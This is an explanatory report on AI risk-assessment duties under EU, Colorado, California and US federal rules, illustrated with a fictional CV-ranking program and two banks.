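The frontier laws apply to developers based on how they trained a model. Another group of laws requires risk assessments based on what an organisation uses AI for, such as hiring, lending, marking exams or policing. These laws can cover a small program that rejects job applicants, but do not cover a far more capable model that only drafts advertisements. The harm also differs. Typically, a system treats thousands of people unfairly in separate decisions, and few of them find out why.

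The EU has the most detailed rules of this kind but has postponed them until December 2027. Colorado repealed the closest US equivalent before it took effect. California's privacy regulations therefore probably impose the most demanding state duty now in force to assess automated decisions.

Winnow is a fictional program from a fictional company called Marske. It reads CVs, scores each one from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job, and ranks the applicants. A bank in Paris and a bank in Los Angeles both want to use it.

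### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. One covers a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, if product safety law requires an outside body to check that product.

The other is through a list of uses in eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces:

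- biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance;
- critical infrastructure, such as safety systems for the water supply;
- education, including admissions, marking and detecting cheating;
- employment, including hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring;
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence;
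- migration, including asylum and visa applications;
- courts and elections.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because someone could ask it to rank CVs. But if the Paris bank set up such a chatbot to rank its applicants, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, would then require the chatbot's original provider to supply documentation and technical access, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

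### Claiming an exception

Some systems on the list pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim an exception if it intends the system only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
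- prepare for an assessment.

No exception applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it will almost always be high-risk.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Employment* classify tools mostly by whether they affect who gets the job. A program that only organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt. So is one that schedules interviews or checks whether an applicant belongs to the bar. A program that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because they rely on it heavily. An exempt program can easily become high-risk. For example, the CV database would be ranking candidates if it started to list the best matches first.

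Winnow is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter at the Paris bank approves each result. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that human involvement does not by itself change the classification.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the final version. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected deadline for the Commission to adopt the final version. The draft still needs correction. For example, it describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

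A provider that claims an exception must write down which condition applies, why it applies, and why the system does not profile anyone, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires registration, so even a system that is wrongly exempted has a public record. National authorities can then ask for the provider's reasoning.

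### The Article 9 risk management cycle

The AI Act has separate requirements for the data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy of high-risk systems. Meeting them will not remove every risk, so Article 9 also requires the provider to look for the risks that remain and reduce them. The process continues for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps, which Marske could apply to Winnow like this:

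1. **Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.** Winnow might give lower scores to people who have taken career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage.
2. **Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.** Busy recruiters might stop reading any CV that scores below 50, although Marske's instructions tell them not to.
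3. **Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from actual use.** Complaints might reveal that Winnow undervalues foreign degrees.
4. **Adopt measures against the risks.** Marske should first try to remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, then add controls for what it cannot remove. It must also give customers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

The provider must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

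Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance. Marske could take 1,000 CVs and make a copy of each with a two-year career break. It decides that the copies must reach the shortlist at least 95 per cent as often as the originals. Winnow shortlists 500 originals but only 400 copies:

400 ÷ 500 = 80 per cent

Winnow fails the test. Marske retrains it to give less weight to gaps between jobs. Winnow then shortlists 500 originals and 485 copies, or 97 per cent as many copies as originals.

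The Act does not set the threshold. In 1978 US agencies adopted 80 per cent as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. If Marske had chosen that figure, the first version would have passed. Marske would have to defend its choice as appropriate to Winnow's purpose, but it makes the initial decision itself, much as a frontier developer chooses its own risk tiers under the EU's Code of Practice.

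Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose most banks in Paris bought Winnow, so that an applicant with one low score had trouble finding work at any of them. That could be the most serious harm Winnow causes, but Marske could argue that no change to Winnow's design would prevent it.

### Conformity assessment

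Before selling Winnow in the EU, Marske must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself under Article 43 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Marske reviews its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and responsibility) and examines its technical documentation. It also confirms that its development process and plan for monitoring Winnow match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers Winnow in the EU database.

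Outside assessors have a role in only one of the eight listed areas, biometrics, so nobody outside Marske would have to look at the career-break test before Winnow went on sale. A national authority could demand the records later, and most breaches of a provider's duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The self-assessment gives the authority something to check, but its deterrent effect depends on how often authorities check.

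AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the relevant product law, which more often involves an outside body. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid using an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet.

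### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Marske can't foresee everything that its customers will do with Winnow. The AI Act therefore requires some *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this applies to:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
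- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set the price of their life or health insurance.

The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Safety systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

A private bank in Paris must therefore do this assessment for its credit-scoring system but not for Winnow, while a city council would need one for Winnow. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect access to important services, but it has little to do with the size of the risk, since losing a job because of a faulty score can easily do more damage than losing a loan.

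The assessment must describe:

- the processes in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

For credit scoring, the Paris bank might write: "The system will score about 40,000 loan applicants a year. It may underestimate the income of self-employed people, because their earnings vary. A loan officer will review every refusal of a self-employed applicant, and anyone we refuse can ask for a second review."

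Article 27 does not expressly require the bank to estimate how likely these harms are or to decide whether they are acceptable. The bank could list a serious risk, describe its complaints procedure and then use the system. A fundamental rights impact assessment can therefore omit two steps of a full risk assessment, although a careful bank would include both.

The Commission has published a stricter method for AI researchers who receive EU funding. The researchers rate both the likelihood and the severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so a researcher can't use a low risk to privacy to offset a high risk of discrimination. The bank does not have to follow this method but could sensibly use it.

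After completing the assessment, the bank sends the results to a national market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must provide. The authority does not have to approve the results. The penalty for ignoring Article 27 is less clear than for most duties. Article 99(4) of the Act, which sets the 3 per cent ceiling, lists the general duties of deployers in Article 26 but not the assessment in Article 27, so the penalty will depend largely on national law.

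### The overlap with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, already requires the Paris bank to assess Winnow. Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* when it plans to process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One example in the law is extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people.

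This assessment must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses and how the organisation will reduce them. It covers much of the same ground as the assessment under Article 27, and the bank would need both for credit scoring. The original AI Act said only that one assessment should "complement" the other. Since the Omnibus, the bank can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the Article 27 assessment.

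It would still have to add anything missing. For example, a data protection assessment might discuss at length how the bank stores applicants' bank statements but say little about how a refused applicant can complain.

### Why the EU postponed its rules

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

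The preamble to the Omnibus gives two main reasons. The technical standards were late, and the national authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the law were not set up on time. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the requirements meant and perhaps pay to redo the work later.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, expressed concern about the delay. One objection to the delay is that companies can comply without harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Another is that it leaves applicants and borrowers without the Act's protections while the use of AI grows.

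The exemption for older systems is harder to defend than the delay itself. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date stays outside these rules until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, placing one unit on the market by then is enough. Marske could sell Winnow to one customer in November 2027 and then sell the same version to hundreds more. A competitor that launched a similar program a month later would have to comply in full.

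Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long. But they give Marske a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

### The state of the standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

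In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard if the consultation on the draft went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation will have to wait for the next version, so the first could contain flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

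Only the standard for quality management systems is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, companies that follow the standard have had a presumption of compliance since 14 October, when the Commission's decision recognising it took effect. Marske could use it to organise its procedures, but not to decide whether 95 per cent is the right threshold.

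The risk management standard would help more with Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that it was still a draft in May, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German standards body was taking comments until 11 November. The standard seems likely to be published in 2027, but that could leave providers only a few months to apply it before December.

### What happened to Colorado's law

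Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess each high-risk system every year.

The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the state's Attorney General confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new bill, told CBS News that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado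 governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The legislature eliminated the impact assessments, along with the risk management programmes and the duty of care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and nothing in the new law replaces the assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when they use automated technology that materially influences an important decision, and explain an unfavourable result. People can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The Attorney General can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

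Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the state has removed important safety and testing requirements. These requirements matter because the remaining rights help people only after a decision. A job applicant can correct a wrong date on her CV, but she can't tell from her own rejection that a program marks down everyone who has taken a career break.

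### California's risk assessments

California's duty comes from privacy law. Voters approved the underlying statute in November 2020 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), and the state's privacy agency finalised the regulations almost five years later, in September 2025. The regulations cover for-profit businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million, and smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data.

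A business must assess processing that poses a significant risk to people's privacy. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* lists the main triggers, including selling personal data and using automated technology for major decisions about jobs, loans, housing, school admissions or healthcare.

The definition of automated technology is narrower than the EU's definition of high-risk AI, because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands Winnow's scores, reviews them alongside other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different decision, the tool may not trigger the duty. The EU's position is nearly the opposite. The narrower definition also gives businesses an incentive to appoint a reviewer who approves everything in practice, though such a reviewer would not meet the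 conditions for human involvement.

An assessment must cover the purpose of the processing, the data, the benefits, the risks and the safeguards, and weigh the risks against the benefits. The harms a business should consider include discrimination. According to *CCPA’s New Era*, by Clearwater, relevant employees must take part, and a developer that supplies the technology must give its customers the information they need.

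The business must finish the assessment before it starts the processing. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change (*California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*). If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the business must finish the assessment by 31 December 2027.

By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the California Privacy Protection Agency an attestation that they completed the risk assessments due in 2026 and 2027. They must also submit "a summary of their risk assessment information", according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The summary consists of basic details such as a contact person, the period covered and the number of assessments. Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) confirms that businesses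 do not file the assessments themselves. The agency or the Attorney General can demand a full assessment, which the business must provide within 30 days.

### Texas and other states

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 but does not require private companies to assess risk. It prohibits them from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The Attorney General can ask a company under investigation about a system's purpose, data, performance and known limitations. A company can defend itself by showing that it follows a recognised risk management framework, which gives companies a reason to assess risk voluntarily.

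Privacy statutes in Texas, Colorado and several other states require an assessment for some kinds of profiling, and Colorado's remained in force after the state repealed its AI Act. These statutes would rarely apply to Winnow because most exclude job applicants and employees, though California's privacy law covers both.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Neither the EU nor California requires such results to be made public. The audit covers only those groups, so it could miss the effect of career breaks on mothers if the tool favoured women without children.

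### The two banks

Suppose Marske starts selling Winnow in February 2027 and both banks begin using it on 1 March 2027. In Los Angeles, Winnow rejects the lower half of applicants without human review. In Paris, a recruiter checks every rejection, because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions of this kind. On 5 June 2028 Marske releases a redesigned version with a new scoring model, and both banks adopt it that day.

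| Place | Duty | Who does it | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Data protection impact assessment | The bank | Before 1 March 2027 | The French data protection authority, if it asks or if the bank can't reduce a high risk |
| Paris | Article 9 risk management and conformity assessment | Marske | Before 5 June 2028 | National authorities on request; the public sees a database entry |
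| Paris | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Nobody, because the bank is private and Winnow does not score credit | None | Nobody |
| Los Angeles | Privacy risk assessment | The bank, with information from Marske | Before 1 March 2027 | The privacy agency or the Attorney General, on request |
| Los Angeles | Attestation and summary information | The bank | 1 April 2028 | The privacy agency |
| Los Angeles | Updated risk assessment | The bank | 20 July 2028, if the redesign is a material change | The privacy agency or the Attorney General, on request |

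The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to the first version of Winnow because Marske put it on the market before December 2027. If Marske never redesigned it, the rules might never apply. For the first 15 months, the Paris bank's only assessment in the table is the one the GDPR would have required anyway.

The Los Angeles bank might write this in its risk assessment:

> Winnow will reject about half of our 20,000 applicants a year without human review and save our recruiters about 3,000 hours. Marske's tests show that applicants with a career break reach the shortlist only 80 per cent as often as others. A recruiter will therefore review every rejected CV that shows a break. With this safeguard, we believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

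The agency would learn from the bank's April 2028 filing only that the bank had completed an assessment, and would have to ask for the rest. The bank has another reason to take the test results seriously, because California's employment regulations prohibit automated hiring tools that discriminate and treat testing for bias as relevant evidence in the employer's defence.

Data collected in Paris could reduce the assessment work needed in Los Angeles. According to Skadden, a business can reuse a GDPR assessment in California if it contains everything the state's regulations require. If the two banks belonged to the same group, they could write one assessment of Winnow and add a section for each jurisdiction.

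For loans, by contrast, the Paris bank will need a fundamental rights assessment for a new credit-scoring system from December 2027. The Los Angeles bank will mostly not need a state risk assessment for its own system, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

Neither bank has to show its assessment to applicants. From 1 January 2027, the bank in California will have to tell applicants that it uses automated technology for such decisions. In Paris, once the high-risk rules apply to Winnow, a rejected applicant will be able to ask the bank to explain the program's role in the decision and to complain to a market surveillance authority.

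## What the US federal government asks of frontier developers now

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the only federal measure that has required frontier developers to report their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. The order covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and how the model performed in adversarial testing.

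The law firm Linklaters describes the order as having imposed testing and reporting requirements, but the reporting duty was clearer. Until official testing guidance existed, a company only had to report the results of any adversarial tests it had run. The order did not require companies to decide whether a risk was acceptable. A company that wilfully withheld information could be prosecuted under the Act and fined up to $10,000, and individuals could also face a year in prison.

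In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then the government has relied on developers' consent and some pressure.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

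By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The federal government therefore probably learns more about some models from these tests than California does from the summaries it receives under SB 53. But CAISI does the testing, and the only follow-up mentioned in its announcement is "voluntary product improvements". The announcement doesn't commit developers to estimate how likely a harm is or to delay a release if the results are bad.

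### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that asks for up to 30 days of access to models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks before the signing.

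The order sets out a procedure that a developer can choose to follow:

1. The developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
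3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get access, so the public may wait longer than that. If the fictional company Fellside wanted to release Tarn to trusted partners on 1 May 2027 and to everyone else on 1 June, the government would get access on 1 April at the earliest.

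The order covers much less than the EU's Code of Practice or the state laws. Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria, because the criteria are classified. The public had no chance to comment on the criteria.

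Officials had 60 days to design the details. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they went through a draft framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

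Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents from people familiar with the discussions and other press reports. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the developer's own employees have limited access to them.

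That last condition could matter a great deal, because developers increasingly use unreleased models in their own work. But it would apply only during the review, and a model that a company never planned to release might never be reviewed. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Some of their developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

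### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September the President signed another order and a safety accord with six companies. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Neither instruction requires anything of developers.

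Developers agreed to do more under the accord. The signatories were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity (CNA, 2026, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*).

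Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Neither company faced legal consequences for not signing, which is fairly good evidence that the accord was voluntary for them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies later agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

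| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

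The auditor can therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit, and has no deadline for finishing. The companies have only promised to "aim" for the board meeting, and they write the standards themselves. Ingleby, the fictional company that tests each model with 20 tasks, could adopt those tasks as its minimum standard and pass. Illinois's audit has a similar weakness, but Illinois at least requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report.

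The table applies the four questions about mandatory duties to each arrangement. Only the 2023 order bound developers without their consent, but even that order did not require them to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who sees the result | What happens if they do not do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, revoked January 2025 | Developers above the compute thresholds | Report training plans, security measures and test results | The government | Possible prosecution |
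| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Give CAISI access to models for testing | The government | No announced penalty |
| Order of 2 June 2026 and its framework | Developers that opt in | Give up to 30 days' access before release to partners | Selected officials | No penalty in the order |
| Order of 29 September 2026 | Federal agencies | Change their terminology and draft a definition | The public | Nothing for developers |
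| Accord and December deadlines | Six companies, by their own promise | Set up controls, an outside audit and a board review | The company's board; the public sees the roadmap | Bad publicity and political pressure |

### Whether developers can refuse

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

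Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Some commentators had little sympathy because the company had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for broad release. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

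Less than two weeks after the ban, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began by giving access to 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, according to Quartz (2026).

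OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration gave it a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether the talks made the model safer.

Nobody has cited a law that required OpenAI to agree. But the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and could reasonably have expected similar treatment if it refused. The June order's assurance that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing" would not have helped, because that clause limits only the section it appears in, and export controls rest on other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review lasted 45 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day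 limit.

The government is also a large customer. In February 2026 the President ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic is challenging it in court. Several competitors have since signed agreements with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

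Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". The dispute did not concern a refusal to test models, but it shows how much pressure the government can apply through procurement. Depending on the administration, that pressure could make a company test more carefully or remove safeguards.

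Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Ropes & Gray wrote more cautiously in June that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected standards. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider leaving time for the 30-day review in their release plans.

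The administration rejects this description. In June the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised working with companies instead of regulating them at the September event. The President said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and called the accord "morally binding".

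Thierer's phrase fits the release of GPT-5.6 well, since officials decided who could use a commercial product and when, but it fits the accord poorly because two of the largest technology companies declined to sign. A real licensing system would also have published criteria and a right of appeal, which OpenAI did not have. In practice, cooperation now looks close to compulsory for a developer with a highly capable model. Officials' requests are much harder to predict, and so far they have not included a documented risk assessment.

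### Laws that could make the promises enforceable

Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal, but a company that misleads people about doing so might break the law.

Consumer protection is probably the most promising route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. If a signatory told customers that an outside auditor was checking its safety controls but had not hired one, the FTC could call that deceptive. It would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. For a first offence, the FTC would usually get an order rather than a fine, but it could seek penalties if the company then broke the order. State attorneys general have similar powers, and California's is already using the state's unfair competition law against OpenAI.

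*Securities law* prohibits listed companies, such as Meta and Nvidia, from misleading investors about material facts. Vague statements rarely lead to liability, so a claim to have "robust internal controls" would be hard to challenge in court. A false statement that the company had hired an auditor by 31 December would be much easier to challenge, though investors would still have to show that it mattered to the share price or to their decisions.

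*Contract law* is a weaker way to enforce the accord. A court would look for definite terms, an exchange and an intention to be legally bound, and "morally binding" suggests that the parties did not intend this. A federal agency could instead write the same promises into a contract to buy AI, which it could end if the company broke them. A company that knowingly lied about them to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

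The president could use the Defense Production Act to bring back mandatory reporting without a new statute, as in the 2023 executive order. But the act's power to demand information lapses unless Congress renews it. Developers could also argue that Congress meant that power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for permanent supervision of AI. No court ruled on that question before the order was revoked.

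None of these laws would require a company to assess its models if it had never promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and some bills in Congress would give the government's testing arrangements legal force.

### CAISSI's role and independence

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After the September order it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes CAISSI's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"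 abroad, which may make European regulators wary of relying on its work.

The centre has never had much money of its own. For the 2024 financial year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, enough to pay for a few dozen specialists at most. The centre has to compete for such specialists with the companies whose models it tests.

CAISSI still does useful technical work. NIST has published its practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring *uplift*, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. Developers could use that guide in the assessments that state and EU law require.

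CAISSI's independence is less secure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. One argument for closer coordination is that the NSA, the White House and the Commerce Department all now help review models. But the White House also negotiates releases with developers and decides which companies the government favours. CAISSI's staff might therefore find it harder to report a serious problem in a favoured company's model, and developers out of favour might trust the centre's findings less.

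### Assessments of the government's own AI

Federal agencies must assess risk when they use AI themselves. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the President, set the rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply.

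Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on people, its costs and when the agency will reassess it. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

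If a federal agency used the fictional program Winnow to rank job applicants, the system would probably count as high-impact. An official would have to sign off on the risk that it marks down people who have taken career breaks. In that respect, the US rules are stricter than those for the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment.

The government enforces the memorandum internally. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. An applicant whom Winnow rejected could not sue under the memorandum. A future president could also withdraw it.

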